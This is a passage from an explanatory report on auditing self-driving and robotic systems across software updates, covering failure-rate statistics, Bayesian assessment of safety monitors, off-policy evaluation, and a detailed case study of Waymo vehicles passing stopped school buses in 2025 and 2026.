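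The ratio of 4.5 is a very uncertain estimate of the change. A 95% interval for the ratio runs from slightly below 1, which would mean no deterioration, to about 43. Waymo uses the same kind of calculation for the intervals around its comparison with human drivers.

If the fleet grew between the two periods, an event would no longer be equally likely to fall in either one. With 20,000 encounters in the first period and 30,000 instead of 20,000 in the second, each event would have a 60% chance of falling in the second, and the probability of 9 or more falling there would rise to 0.12. More thorough reviewing would have a similar effect. If a complaint led the company to check every hand-held sign after the update, it would find more failures even if the vehicles drove as before.

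After the developer corrects the fault, someone has to decide when there is enough evidence that the correction worked. If the old failure rate was exactly 4.5 in 10,000, then by the rule of three it would take about 6,700 encounters without a failure to rule that rate out. But the rate is an estimate from nine events, and allowing for this uncertainty raises the requirement to about 7,900. A fleet that meets such signs 100 times a day would need 79 days without a failure, and the developer may well have installed another release by then.

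### Testing many behaviours at once

An auditor with a year of logs will rarely test just one behaviour. Suppose the auditor compares two releases on 20 behaviours, none of which has changed, and flags any result that had less than a 5% chance of occurring. If the tests are independent and each has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64.

An auditor who tests 200 behaviours should expect about ten false alarms. False alarms also arise, less visibly, when an auditor splits the data on a single behaviour by city, weather, speed and time of day until one group shows a difference.

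A simple correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For 20 behaviours, each result would need a probability below 0.0025. The hand-held sign result, at 0.033, would no longer count as significant. All 11 events would have to fall in the second period, because the probability of 10 or more falling there is 0.006.

This correction prevents most false alarms but makes it easy to miss a real deterioration, which is usually the more serious mistake in a safety audit. It seems better to use the first set of missions to identify suspicious behaviours and then test only those on new missions. If three behaviours out of 200 look suspicious, the auditor runs only three tests in the second round and can set a strict threshold without losing much ability to detect a real deterioration. The second round needs new data because the events that put a behaviour on the list will make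 it look bad.

### Counting the errors of a safety monitor

Someone must decide which log entries are failures before doing any of these calculations. Salako and Muhammad describe how to do this for a safety monitor, a component that either allows the vehicle's planned movement or intervenes.

Each time the monitor makes a decision counts as one observation, however many camera images it used. An analyst then applies a rule, fixed in advance and independent of the monitor's own scores, that says whether intervention was needed. For decisions to intervene, this requires a reconstruction of what would otherwise have happened. Comparing the decision with the rule gives four possible results:

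| | Intervention was needed | Intervention was not needed |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor intervened | True alarm | False alarm |
| Monitor allowed the plan | Missed hazard | Correct approval |

Finally, the analyst keeps only the decisions made under one software version and in one set of conditions, such as dry urban junctions in daylight at 10 to 15 metres per second. In Salako and Muhammad's synthetic log, the remaining 50,000 decisions include two false alarms and two missed hazards.

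The observed error rate is 4 in 50,000, but an assessor will often have other evidence too, such as test results from before deployment. Bayesian inference can combine the two. Before looking at the log, the assessor ordinarily chooses a *prior*, which assigns a probability to every possible error rate, but few assessors can justify that much detail.

In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only what the earlier evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that the monitor makes at most one error in 100,000 decisions. Many priors fit that statement, and the method finds the one that gives the least support to the safety claim.

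Suppose the claim is that the monitor makes at most one error in 10,000 decisions, and the log contains 10,000 decisions without an error. The least favourable prior puts 90% of its weight on a rate of exactly 1 in 100,000, the worst that the assessor's belief allows. It puts the other 10% just above 1 in 10,000, the unacceptable rate that is most compatible with a clean log. The chance of a clean log is about 0.905 at the first rate and 0.368 at the second, so the assessor's confidence in the claim becomes

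(0.9 × 0.905) / (0.9 × 0.905 + 0.1 × 0.368) = 0.957.

The rule of three would require about 30,000 clean decisions to support the same limit with 95% confidence. This method needs fewer only because it starts from the initial 90%, so anyone using it should explain where that figure came from.

#### When the log doesn't give the type of error

Some logs record errors without distinguishing false alarms from missed hazards. Salako and Muhammad's main finding is that this missing detail makes no difference while there are no errors, but can make an enormous difference after even one.

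In their example, the assessor starts with 90% confidence in an extremely low error rate, about 1 in 9 billion. The monitor makes roughly 900 billion correct decisions and then one error, which reduces the assessor's confidence. They calculate how many further correct decisions would restore it to 95%:

| What the assessor knows | Further correct decisions needed |
|---|---|
| An error occurred, type unknown | About 10 billion |
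| The type of error, and a minimum plausible rate for each type | About 10 trillion |
| The type of error, but only a minimum plausible rate for both types together | No number is enough |

A fleet of 3,000 vehicles, each making ten such decisions a second around the clock, would take about four days to make 10 billion decisions and more than ten years to make 10 trillion.

Suppose that a good monitor raises one false alarm in 100,000 decisions but misses only one hazard in a billion. An error in 50,000 decisions would not be unusual for such a monitor. But if the log shows that the error was a missed hazard, the assessor has strong reason to doubt that the monitor is good, because a good monitor would have had only about one chance in 20,000 of missing a hazard in that many decisions. An assessor whose log doesn't record the type of error can't make this argument, even with the least favourable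 prior.

The method is therefore conservative only for the data it is given. When the error types are missing, Salako and Muhammad recommend doing the calculation for every possible combination and using the lowest confidence. If the log of 50,000 decisions had recorded four errors without their types, there would be five combinations to try, from no false alarms to four.

The "no number is enough" result concerns what the evidence can prove and does not estimate how dangerous the monitor is. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that nobody could have chosen the least favourable prior in advance, because it depends on which errors later occurred. They also describe their reliability targets as illustrative.

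The calculation also treats decisions as independent, which is a greater practical difficulty because a monitor deciding ten times a second will face almost the same scene each time. When Salako and Muhammad allowed for some doubt about independence, a growing number of clean decisions at first raised the assessor's confidence but eventually lowered it towards zero. Easy conditions can also produce a very long clean run. Salako and Muhammad's results apply only between significant software updates.

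### Judging a new policy from an old policy's logs

A new release has no missions of its own, but the old release's logs may contain some of the actions it would take. Suppose that when a van blocks the lane, the old policy waits 99% of the time and pulls out around it 1% of the time. The new policy would do each half the time. An auditor can estimate how the new policy would perform by giving each logged encounter an *importance weight*,

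*w* = π_new(*a* | *s*) / π_old(*a* | *s*),

where each π is the probability that the policy takes action *a* in situation *s*. Pulling out gets a weight of 0.50/0.01 = 50, and waiting gets 0.50/0.99, or about 0.5. The auditor multiplies each outcome by its weight and takes the average.

In 1,000 logged encounters, the old policy would have pulled out about ten times, and the estimate for the new policy depends almost entirely on those ten. Suppose that one of them forced an oncoming driver to brake hard, and that waiting never did. The estimated rate of forced hard braking under the new policy is then 50 × 1/1,000, or 5%. With two such events it would be 10%, and with none it would be zero.

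If the old policy never pulled out, calculating the weight would mean dividing by zero, and the auditor would need a further assumption, such as that pulling out around a van is much like pulling out around a parked car. This problem is probably common, because many planners choose the option with the best score. Such a planner always does the same thing in the same situation, so its logs contain no alternatives.

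Weights also grow quickly over a sequence of actions. If the new policy is twice as likely to take each of ten logged actions, the combined weight is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Li and colleagues use a method that avoids this multiplication. They compare how often each policy gets into a situation and takes a given action there:

*w*(*s*, *a*) = *d*(*s*, *a*) / *q*(*s*, *a*),

where *d* is the share of the new policy's driving that consists of that situation and action, and *q* is the share in the logs. This also takes account of the fact that a policy which pulls out more often will spend more time in the oncoming lane.

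### Choosing extra test runs

Li and colleagues use the term *audit blind spots* for combinations of situation and action that the new policy would often reach but the logs rarely contain. They measure the overall mismatch by

Ψ = Σ *d*(*s*, *a*)² / *q*(*s*, *a*),

added up over all the combinations. If the logs match the new policy's driving exactly, Ψ is 1. For the blocked lane it is 0.5²/0.01 + 0.5²/0.99, or about 25. Dividing the 1,000 logs by 25 gives 40, which is roughly how many logs from the new policy itself would be equally informative. If testers added 50 runs in which the vehicle always pulled out, Ψ would fall to 4.6, and the combined 1,050 logs would be worth about 226.

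Choosing the best runs is harder than this, because testers cannot place a vehicle in any situation they like. It has to drive there, and each action affects which situations come next. Li and colleagues' procedure deals with this in rounds:

1. Use the logs to estimate how each action changes the situation.
2. Estimate which combinations the new policy would reach, and how often.
3. Find a way of driving that is physically possible and reduces Ψ as much as it can.
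4. Carry out some test runs that way, add them to the logs and repeat.

The researchers used three rounds and then estimated the new policy's average score from all the data together.

The simplest test was a grid of 15 squares with a wall between the start and the goal. The old policy mostly wandered around the left side, while the new one usually took the detour to the goal, where it earned nearly all its points. With 100 logs from the old policy, the estimate of the new policy's score had an average squared error of 8.81. The logs alone were almost useless, since the correct score was 3.016 and an estimate of zero would have had a squared error of 9.10. Adding five chosen runs reduced the error to 0.085. Adding five runs of the new policy reduced it to 0.744, and adding five runs with random actions reduced it only to 8.49. Using 500 logs from the old policy instead still gave an error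 of 5.67.

The second relevant test used real traffic scenes from Waymo's public motion data, each about nine seconds long, in a simulator. The "old policy" was the recorded human driver, and the new one was a trained network. The score was a penalty for leaving the road or overlapping another object. With 1,000 logs and ten added runs, the error fell from 0.0382 to 0.0248.

These figures are the square roots of average squared errors, so they are not directly comparable with those from the grid. On the same scale, the squared error fell by a factor of about 2.4 in traffic and about 104 in the grid.

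Several differences between the tests probably contributed to this. In the grid, nearly all the error came from one region that the logs hardly reached, and a few runs were enough to explore it. The grid has only 60 combinations of square and move, while the traffic scenes have 1,000, because Li and colleagues sorted situations into 40 groups and actions into 25. Ten short runs can visit only some of those. They also made up only 1% of the combined data, compared with almost 5% in the grid.

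Grouping also introduces errors, because two scenes in the same group may differ in ways that matter. The results fit this explanation. The error fell to 1.13 with 50 runs but was 1.43 with 100 and 1.39 with 200, so something other than too few runs seems to have limited the accuracy. In one setting, with 500 logs and 100 runs, running the new policy itself gave a slightly lower error than the chosen runs (1.55 against 1.72), but the difference was within the margin of error.

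The traffic test still supports the main argument for adding runs. Going from 500 to 2,000 logs without adding runs reduced the error only from 4.03 to 3.77. A company with millions of miles from an old policy may therefore learn more about a new one from a few dozen well-chosen tests than from another year of the same driving.

But the method estimates an average score, which is a poor measure of rare failures. If one scene in 10,000 gave the new policy an extra penalty of 1, its average would change by 0.0001, less than a hundredth of the smallest error in the traffic tests. Li and colleagues leave estimating worst outcomes to future work.

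## Auditing a system that changes between or during missions

Logs from an old release are only weak evidence of how often a new one will fail, but they are a quick way to find decisions that differ between the two. Any fault an update introduces must appear somewhere as a changed decision, and reviewers can check the changed decisions much faster than all the missions.

### Running two releases on the same logs

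The auditor replays the same recordings through the old and new releases and lists the encounters in which they chose different actions. Two planners rarely brake equally hard, so the auditor might count a difference only if one release brakes at least 1 metre per second squared harder than the other, or if they pick different lanes. Only the first difference in each encounter is reliable, because the recording after that point follows the old release's choice.

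Running the old release twice also helps, because timing and rounding can make identical software give different outputs. If the two runs disagree in 80 encounters, a similar number of the differences between the releases may not be due to the change in software.

In an invented example, 20,000 recorded encounters produce 600 differences. A program sorts them into better, worse and neutral by checking both plans in each pair against reference labels and traffic rules. Reviewers then look at every difference marked worse and a random sample of the rest.

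| Program's verdict on the new release | Differences | Reviewed | Reviewers: better | Reviewers: worse | Reviewers: neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 240 | 40 | 34 | 2 | 4 |
| Worse | 60 | 60 | 9 | 42 | 9 |
| Neutral | 300 | 50 | 3 | 4 | 43 |

The reviewers judged 2 of the 40 "better" cases to be worse, which implies about 12 in the full 240. They also judged 4 of the 50 neutral cases to be worse, which implies about 24 in 300. Adding the 42 confirmed cases gives 78 changes for the worse, compared with the 60 the program reported. The same calculation gives 231 changes for the better. The estimate of 24 is rough, because 4 in 50 is compatible with anything from about 7 to 58 in 300.

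Reviewers need to record what changed and how serious each change was. If most of the 231 improvements are slightly smoother stops and ten of the 78 regressions are failures to give way to cyclists, the developer shouldn't install the new release, even though the improvements outnumber the regressions.

The comparison also misses every error that the two releases share, because nobody looked at the other 19,400 encounters, in which they made the same decision. If neither release responds to hand-held stop signs, the list will not include any encounters with them.

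### Shadow running

In *shadow running*, the new release computes decisions on the vehicle while the old release or a human driver stays in control, and the vehicle logs where their decisions differ. The new release receives complete live sensor data, including moments that no trigger would have saved, and is tested in current roadworks and weather. Engineers can also see whether it runs fast enough on the vehicle's computer, although two releases sharing one computer may slow each other down.

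Shadow running can't show what would happen if the new release were in control. If a parked van blocks the lane, the new release might choose to pull out around it while the old release, which is in control, waits. A tenth of a second later the vehicle is still behind the van, so the new release makes the same choice again. Five seconds of waiting log this one disagreement 50 times. None of those entries shows whether the new release would have dealt properly with an oncoming car once the vehicle was halfway out.

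Small steering errors go undetected for a similar reason. The controlling release keeps bringing the vehicle back to the middle of the lane, so a network that would drift onto the kerb within ten seconds if it were steering could run in shadow for months without anyone noticing. Other drivers also respond only to what the vehicle does, which the new release does not influence.

*Procedure for the Safety Assessment of an Autonomous Vehicle Using Real-World Scenarios* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2020) proposes making approval for road testing conditional on continuous monitoring, with the applicant uploading detailed driving data. The same condition would suit a new software release, because its first missions in control of the vehicle provide the first evidence of what its decisions lead to on the road.

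### Carrying evidence over to a new release

According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), testing supports a reliability claim only for the version tested, so developers cannot simply count an old release's safe miles towards a new one. Engineers can fit a trend to the number of takeovers across successive versions, but reliability may not improve with every version, so each one still needs some road testing. For learned components, using any data from earlier versions is probably infeasible, according to the paper, because nobody can explain the networks well enough.

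An engineer who changes a speed threshold in the code can usually list the situations the change will affect. But retraining can change every weight in a network, so extra training on traffic cones could alter its response to pedestrians.

Still, "infeasible" seems a little too strong if the assessor is willing to state an assumption and defend it. Salako and Muhammad cite several papers on arguing for the safety of an improved vehicle from its operation before the change. A simple argument of this kind relies on the belief that the new release is no worse than the old one. If the new release's failure rate is above some limit *L*, then either the old release's rate was above *L* too, or the new release is worse. Therefore

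P(new rate > *L*) ≤ P(old rate > *L*) + P(new release is worse).

Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that the old release fails in at most 1 in 10,000 encounters, and 90% sure that the new release is no worse. The assessor can then be at least 85% sure that the new release meets the same limit.

Missions with the new release can then add to this evidence. Conservative Bayesian inference gives 95% confidence in a failure rate of at most 3 in 10,000 after about 6,000 encounters without a failure. The rule of three, which uses no earlier evidence, requires 10,000. This reduction in encounters depends entirely on the assessor being 90% sure that the new release is no worse, and it disappears if the assessor is only 75% sure.

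A release comparison can support such a belief, but only for situations in the logs. One of the papers that Salako and Muhammad cite starts instead from some prior confidence that the software is free of faults. Such confidence is hard to justify for a trained network, because it has no complete specification against which to check for faults.

Reusing evidence from before an update is easier to defend when the update affects only part of the drive. If it changes only code that runs in school zones, and digital fingerprints confirm that the weights are identical, most of the motorway evidence should still apply. The auditor would still have to check that the new code doesn't delay anything else. If the update retrains a perception network that every part of the drive relies on, its effects can't be limited to one part in this way.

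A similar problem arises when an unchanged release is used in another city or in winter for the first time. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) proposes a conservative Bayesian framework for reusing evidence gathered before a change of context.

### A robot that learns as it walks

Some systems keep learning during the mission. *Wild Visual Navigation* (Mattamala, Frey and colleagues, 2024) describes a four-legged robot that can tell which ground it can cross after a human operator has driven it for a few minutes. A large pre-trained network converts parts of the camera image into lists of 90 or 384 numbers. A small network then learns, on board the robot, to turn each list into a score from 0 (impassable) to 1 (fully passable).

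The teacher is the robot's own movement. The system compares the velocity that the operator or planner commanded with the velocity that the robot achieved:

*e* = ½[(*c*₁ − *v*₁)² + (*c*₂ − *v*₂)²],

where *c* is the commanded velocity, *v* is the actual one, and the subscripts stand for the two horizontal directions. After smoothing *e*, the system converts it to a score,

τ = σ(−*k*(*e* − *e*₀)),

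where σ keeps the score between 0 and 1, *e*₀ is the error that gives a score of 0.5, and *k* sets how sharply the score falls around it. With invented settings of *k* = 30 and *e*₀ = 0.1, a robot that walks forward at the commanded 0.8 metres per second gives the ground a score of 0.95. If its feet slip and it manages only 0.2 metres per second, the score is 0.08.

The robot gets these scores only for ground it has stepped on, so the system projects its footprints back onto earlier images, taken when that ground was still ahead. It divides each image into segments, often about 100, and gives each segment the average score of the footprints in it. Segments without footprints get a zero, and the more a segment resembles ground the robot has crossed, the less its zero counts in training.

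At each training step, the system picks eight stored images at random and adjusts the weights. Every five seconds it passes the latest weights to the process that scores new images. In an Oxford park, the scores were very poor after 21 seconds, but after about two minutes the network could distinguish passable dirt from a tree. In a woodland test, after two minutes of teaching, the robot reached all eight goals, which the operator had deliberately placed behind trees.

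#### How it could learn the wrong thing

The robot might slip on mud hidden under tall grass. The camera shows only grass, so the system would attach the low score to the grass. If this is the first tall grass of the mission, the network may learn that all tall grass is impassable.

More experience could correct this. The training penalises squared errors, so for ground that looks the same, the network tends towards the average score. Three good crossings at 0.95 would raise the average from 0.08 to about 0.7. But a planner that avoids tall grass won't make those crossings, so the mistake can last until an operator drives the robot through some. The smoothing would also reduce the effect of a very brief slip on the score. Mattamala and colleagues don't report this failure, but they list the use of this movement-based score among the main limitations to investigate.

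They do report the opposite mistake. On one park run they loosened two settings so that the system accepted more ground as passable, and the operator had to correct the robot's heading when it went towards patches of mud that looked like the footpath. Learning was already off, so the weights were not changing. Bad labels can also come from how the system divides an image. The original method sometimes put part of a wooden wall in the same segment as some grass, so walking on the grass could teach the network that the wall was passable.

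#### What to save

Saving the small network's weights as they change takes little storage. With 384 numbers as input, the network has about 120,000 weights, which take up roughly half a megabyte. Saving a copy every five seconds uses less than 350 megabytes an hour, about as much as the car sensors described earlier produce in a third of a second.

Each copy of the network needs a record of when it came into use. The reviewer can then run one recorded image of tall grass through successive copies to find out when its score fell. If the score was 0.90 with the copy from 10:04:10 and 0.31 with the copy from 10:04:25, the cause is probably among the examples that the network trained on in those 15 seconds. The reviewer can test a suspected example by repeating the training without it.

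To audit a network that learns during a mission, investigators need a log of the training examples, the order in which the network used them, and the labels they had at the time. A patch of ground may have a label of zero until the robot walks over it a minute later, so the labels at the end of the mission are not the ones the network learned from at the start. The log must also include the training program's internal state and the settings, since in one case a change of settings sent the robot towards mud.

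A reviewer would need more than the sensor recording to reconstruct the exact network a robot used. Mattamala and colleagues retrained their network from scratch five times on the same recording for each method they compared, and the learning curves varied between runs. A reviewer who retrained the network from that recording would get one similar to the network the robot used as it walked through the park, but probably not identical.

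### Retraining mine detectors in days

Developers more often retrain between missions, and the US Navy says it can now do this very quickly for underwater vehicles that look for mines. Edwards's *DIU, Navy Issue Success Memos to 5 Machine Learning Operations Toolset Providers* reports the announcement by the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology. In an exercise in autumn 2023, the Navy collected sensor data, trained new models on a wider range of threats and sent them back to the operators. The tools, part of Project AMMO, cut update time by 97%. *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino* (2026), a Reuters report in Military Times, reports that updates used to take up to six months, so a 97% cut would leave five or six days.

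Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) describes an award that extended the programme beyond mines. In April 2026 the software company Domino Data Lab won a further contract, worth $16.6 million for the first year and about $99.7 million if it runs until 2031, according to the Department of War's *Contracts for April 22, 2026* (2026). Military Times links this contract to clearing Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz.

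Domino's *Mean time to effect* (2026) says that retraining went from 12 months to six days and deployment from six months to six days, a different starting point from the one given earlier. Domino also sells the product, so the speed claims need some care. More importantly for an audit, none of these accounts gives the number of mines that an updated model missed.

The pipeline includes some review. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Fiddler Labs — AMMO* describes model validation before redeployment and tools that detect when incoming images start to differ from the training data. Slides by a Navy captain, Chen (2025), list "model lineage", which would let an auditor trace a model back to its data and its predecessors. But a list of tools doesn't show how much checking each update gets.

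A lot of checking could fit into a few days. A computer can run the old and new models on an archive of labelled sonar images overnight and list the contacts on which they differ. Two analysts, each spending two minutes per contact, can review 360 contacts in a six-hour day. The comparison should use the versions compiled for the vehicle's hardware, because compiling can change a model's outputs slightly.

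Six days would probably not be enough time to lay dummy mines and survey them again. The team may also have very few images of a new type of mine. If it keeps ten for testing and the model finds the mine in all ten, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. Reviewers can therefore check fairly well whether a six-day update has damaged old abilities, but only weakly whether the model can now detect the new mine. It would make sense to run the old and new models side by side on the sonar images from the first few surveys.

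The U.S. Navy's 2023 call for proposals, *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, also asks for algorithms that learn in the field from operators' decisions "without affecting prior performance". To show that, someone would have to repeat the release comparison on old data after every update. If an operator dismisses a mine as a rock, the system may learn to ignore others like it, and the log would record the mistake as an ordinary rejected contact. The call requires a check against target data from the government, which could reveal the mistake if the data include that kind of mine.

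### When audited failures become training data

The failures an audit finds are excellent training examples, and Waymo uses events flagged by its Critic to create some. But once a developer trains a network on these failures, they are no longer a good test of it. If reviewers collect 200 failures and the retrained network passes 196 of them, the developer knows that the network has learned those cases, but not whether it will do any better on new ones, such as another road worker holding a sign.

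The comparison with the old release is misleading too. Every case is in the set because the old release failed it, so the old release starts with a score of zero. It might pass 20 of them if run again with slightly different timing. The set also contains no cases that the old release handled well, so it can't show where the new release does worse.

The remedy is to hold some cases back before training starts. The developer might train on 150 of the failures while someone outside the team keeps the other 50. If the new release then passes 147 of the 150 but only 31 of the 50, its success rate on new cases of this kind is probably nearer 62% than 98%. All the data from one event, and preferably from one site, has to go in the same set. Two frames of the same road worker a tenth of a second apart are almost copies, so if one were used for training and the other for testing, the test would mostly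 measure how well the system had memorised the training data.

An outside assessor does not automatically provide tests that the developer has never seen. In de Gelder and Op den Camp's procedure, the applicant supplies the test descriptions, and the assessor physically repeats some of the tests, partly as spot checks. These checks can show whether the applicant reported its results accurately, but a developer could still have trained on every test in advance. The assessor would need to add some unseen tests.

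Their rating scheme would help to keep those cases secret. The applicant reports only "fail", "acceptable", "fair" or "good" for each test, to protect its confidential data. An assessor could similarly give the developer only one grade for the whole held-back set. If the grade was poor, the developer would know that something was wrong but not which cases to fix.

A more direct drawback of holding cases back is that the developer knowingly leaves examples of a dangerous error out of training. This may matter little when there are 200 failures, but with only 12 it could determine whether the correction works.

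A held-back set also becomes less reliable with repeated use, even if nobody trains on it. If a developer tests ten candidate releases that would each pass 80% of such cases in the long run, the best of the ten can be expected to pass about 44 of the 50, or 88%, by luck alone, assuming their results are independent. The auditor therefore has to limit how often the developer can use the set, and replace it from time to time with recent failures. The old cases can then go into training, but a fleet that rarely fails will take a long time to supply new ones.

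## A worked case: Waymo vehicles and stopped school buses

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo discovered that a new release was making some of its vehicles drive past stopped school buses. It traced the cause and updated the fleet within eight weeks of the first known event. After the update, its vehicles passed more stopped buses, at least once following a quite different sequence of events.

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, as CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) notes. The stop arm is a stop sign that swings out from the side of the bus.

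### What changed in August

Waymo explained the fault in the recall report it filed that December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its vehicles have a feature that keeps them from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The feature was older and had not caused this behaviour before. The release of 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September, changed the method for predicting what other road users intend to do. A vehicle running it could then fail as follows:

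1. It stops, or begins to stop, for a school bus with its lights flashing.
2. The software wrongly concludes that the vehicle is in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle.
3. Clearing the way takes priority over waiting.
4. The vehicle drives on while the bus's signals are still active.

The failure required both parts, much as LAV's stop behind the red truck required both a misreading and a low threshold. An engineer who reviewed only the older feature would have found no change in it.

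Waymo corrected the priorities, so that clearing the way no longer outweighs waiting for a bus with active signals, but it does not mention correcting the predictions. The software may therefore still wrongly predict that the vehicle is blocking a bus, without acting on that prediction. Waymo also doesn't say whether the new prediction method involved retrained weights, new code or both. The behaviour recurred and the designers rejected it once they saw it, but an outsider can't tell from the filing whether training produced it.

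Running the August release and its predecessor on old recordings and comparing their outputs might have exposed the change before deployment. This method, called open-loop replay, suits this fault better than most, because once a vehicle has stopped, its recorded sensor data remain valid until one of the releases drives off. But the recordings would need to include many stopped school buses, and a company testing a release in July has few recent ones because schools are closed. The filing doesn't describe what tests Waymo ran.

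### Eight weeks from first event to fix

On 22 September, a Waymo vehicle slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo's field monitoring found the event, which had not led to a citation. The company later determined that it was the first known case of the fault. Its engineers identified the cause in October while analysing a rise in how often vehicles passed buses with the stop arm out. A single pass could have had many explanations, but the rise came soon after a new release, which gave the engineers good reason to look at what had changed.

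On 30 October, Waymo's field safety committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next scheduled release. The company installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all from 25 September to 14 November, and knew of no collisions.

The monitoring had some value, because a recorder that saves data only after a crash would have saved none of these passes. But Waymo had its first example 38 days before it decided on the correction, and all 12 citations came after that example. The filing does not estimate how many passes the monitoring missed.

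### What people outside the company saw

Also on 22 September, a Waymo vehicle in Atlanta drove around a school bus while children were getting off. The local station WXIA-TV aired video of a vehicle doing this, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). On 17 October, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation, and described the event in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The vehicle came out of a side street to the right of the bus and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, past the extended stop arm.

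The Atlanta event and Waymo's first known event share a date, but neither filing identifies them as the same incident. Waymo described a vehicle that slowed to 5 mph, while NHTSA described one that stopped. Waymo also gave a different explanation for Atlanta that October, saying the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible from the vehicle's angle, as quoted in ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* If so, the vehicle lacked information about the signals, which is a different problem from concluding that it was blocking the bus. Its initial stop doesn't show that it detected the signals, because a vehicle leaving a side street may have to stop anyway.

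No crash had occurred, so the federal crash-reporting order did not require Waymo to report the event. NHTSA's form lists one media report and none from the manufacturer. The agency noted that the fleet was driving about two million miles a week and concluded that "the likelihood of other prior similar incidents is high".

Records in Austin, Texas, supported that conclusion. The school district had fitted cameras to all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. In the review process described in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, software flags possible violations, the camera company's staff filter them, and school police decide whether to send a citation to the vehicle's owner.

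These cameras let reviewers see how the vehicles behaved without relying on Waymo's perception or logging rules. By 20 November, the district had documented 19 passes since the start of the school year. In one, a child who had just crossed in front of the Waymo vehicle was still in the road when it drove past the bus. The cameras record violations but not the times a Waymo vehicle waited correctly, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. A city without such cameras could also have as many passes without reporting any of them.

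The district complained that five of the passes happened after Waymo said, in a letter of 5 November, that the updates were in place. Waymo did not finish installing them until 17 November, so vehicles with the old software may have been responsible. On 24 November, NHTSA's head of defect investigations emailed to ask whether Waymo had a suitable fix and would file a recall for it (Topka, 2025). Waymo's safety board decided on a recall on 2 December, and the company filed it for 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. All of them had the fix by then, so the recall mainly put the fault and the fix on the public record.

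The recall could not account for all 19 passes the district had seen. Even if all 12 linked citations came from Austin, at least seven passes fall outside them. The same fault may have caused some of these without Waymo connecting them with a citation. Others may have had another cause, which a correction aimed at one mechanism would not have fixed.

### The regulator's questions

NHTSA had meanwhile sent Waymo 12 requests, many with several parts, in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). For each incident, it asked for the exact software version, how Waymo had learned of the event, and video from at least 30 seconds before the possible violation until 30 seconds after it. It also asked for any video of remote staff helping the vehicle, and a reconstruction showing the vehicle's planned path alongside the predicted paths of other road users.

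An investigator could use those predicted paths to look for the August fault. A vehicle that waited too briefly because it had not recognised the stop arm might look the same on video, but its log should not contain a prediction that it was blocking the bus.

The agency defined the incidents by what the vehicle did, whatever the reason, and included passing a bus that was only starting to extend its stop arm. Waymo's count of 12 citations covers only failures with one cause. Both ways of counting are reasonable, but a fix can prevent every failure of the kind Waymo counted while the agency's count keeps growing.

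### A wrong answer on Oltorf Street

The Austin cameras kept recording violations. Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year by 1 December, and FOX 7 Austin lists further violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, which brought the total to 24.

During this period Waymo and the district also ran a four-hour joint test, using two Waymo cars and seven district buses of different makes. Waymo said it was collecting data on light patterns and conditions, which suggests that its engineers were also examining how well the vehicles recognised the signals. The district's transport director complained of two or three more violations afterwards. Those violations are weak evidence that the test was unhelpful, because the data could improve the fleet only after Waymo had used them in a later release.

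The violation on 12 January is the best documented. The NTSB published its preliminary account in March as *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 on a clear morning, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo vehicle coming the other way was the first to stop for it.

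The Waymo vehicle then sent a question to remote staff: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The vehicle drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and no one crashed.

The Oltorf Street incident would look much like the recalled fault on the bus's video, since in both cases a vehicle stopped and then drove on too soon. But in the recalled fault, the software itself wrongly determined that the vehicle should clear the way, while on Oltorf Street the vehicle waited until a person gave it a false description of the scene. An auditor who had the video and the planned path but not the operator messages could easily have concluded that the November correction had failed.

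The agent's answer may not be the whole explanation, and the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. An auditor would also want to know what the agent could see on the screen, and why the software needed help with a bus displaying its signals in clear daylight. Replaying the recorded images could help explain why it needed help by showing how confident the network was about the lights and the stop arms. Changing the agent's answer to "Yes" in a simulation could test whether the vehicle would have waited.

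Waymo says its main correction in November changed how the software ranked two priorities. Testing the correction on the September and October events could show that those vehicles would now wait, but not how remote staff would answer a question in January. To find wrong answers from remote staff, the company would also have to audit their answers, for example by having a second person check a random sample against the recorded images.

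The NTSB is also investigating a Waymo vehicle's passing of a stopped school bus on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026). In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, safety researcher Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it would appear in early 2027 at the soonest.

### Flooded roads and construction zones

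Waymo filed two other recalls for driving behaviour in 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the first, which covered vehicles that could detect a flooded lane on a faster road and slow down without stopping. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that it affected nearly 3,800 vehicles. As an interim measure, Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps.

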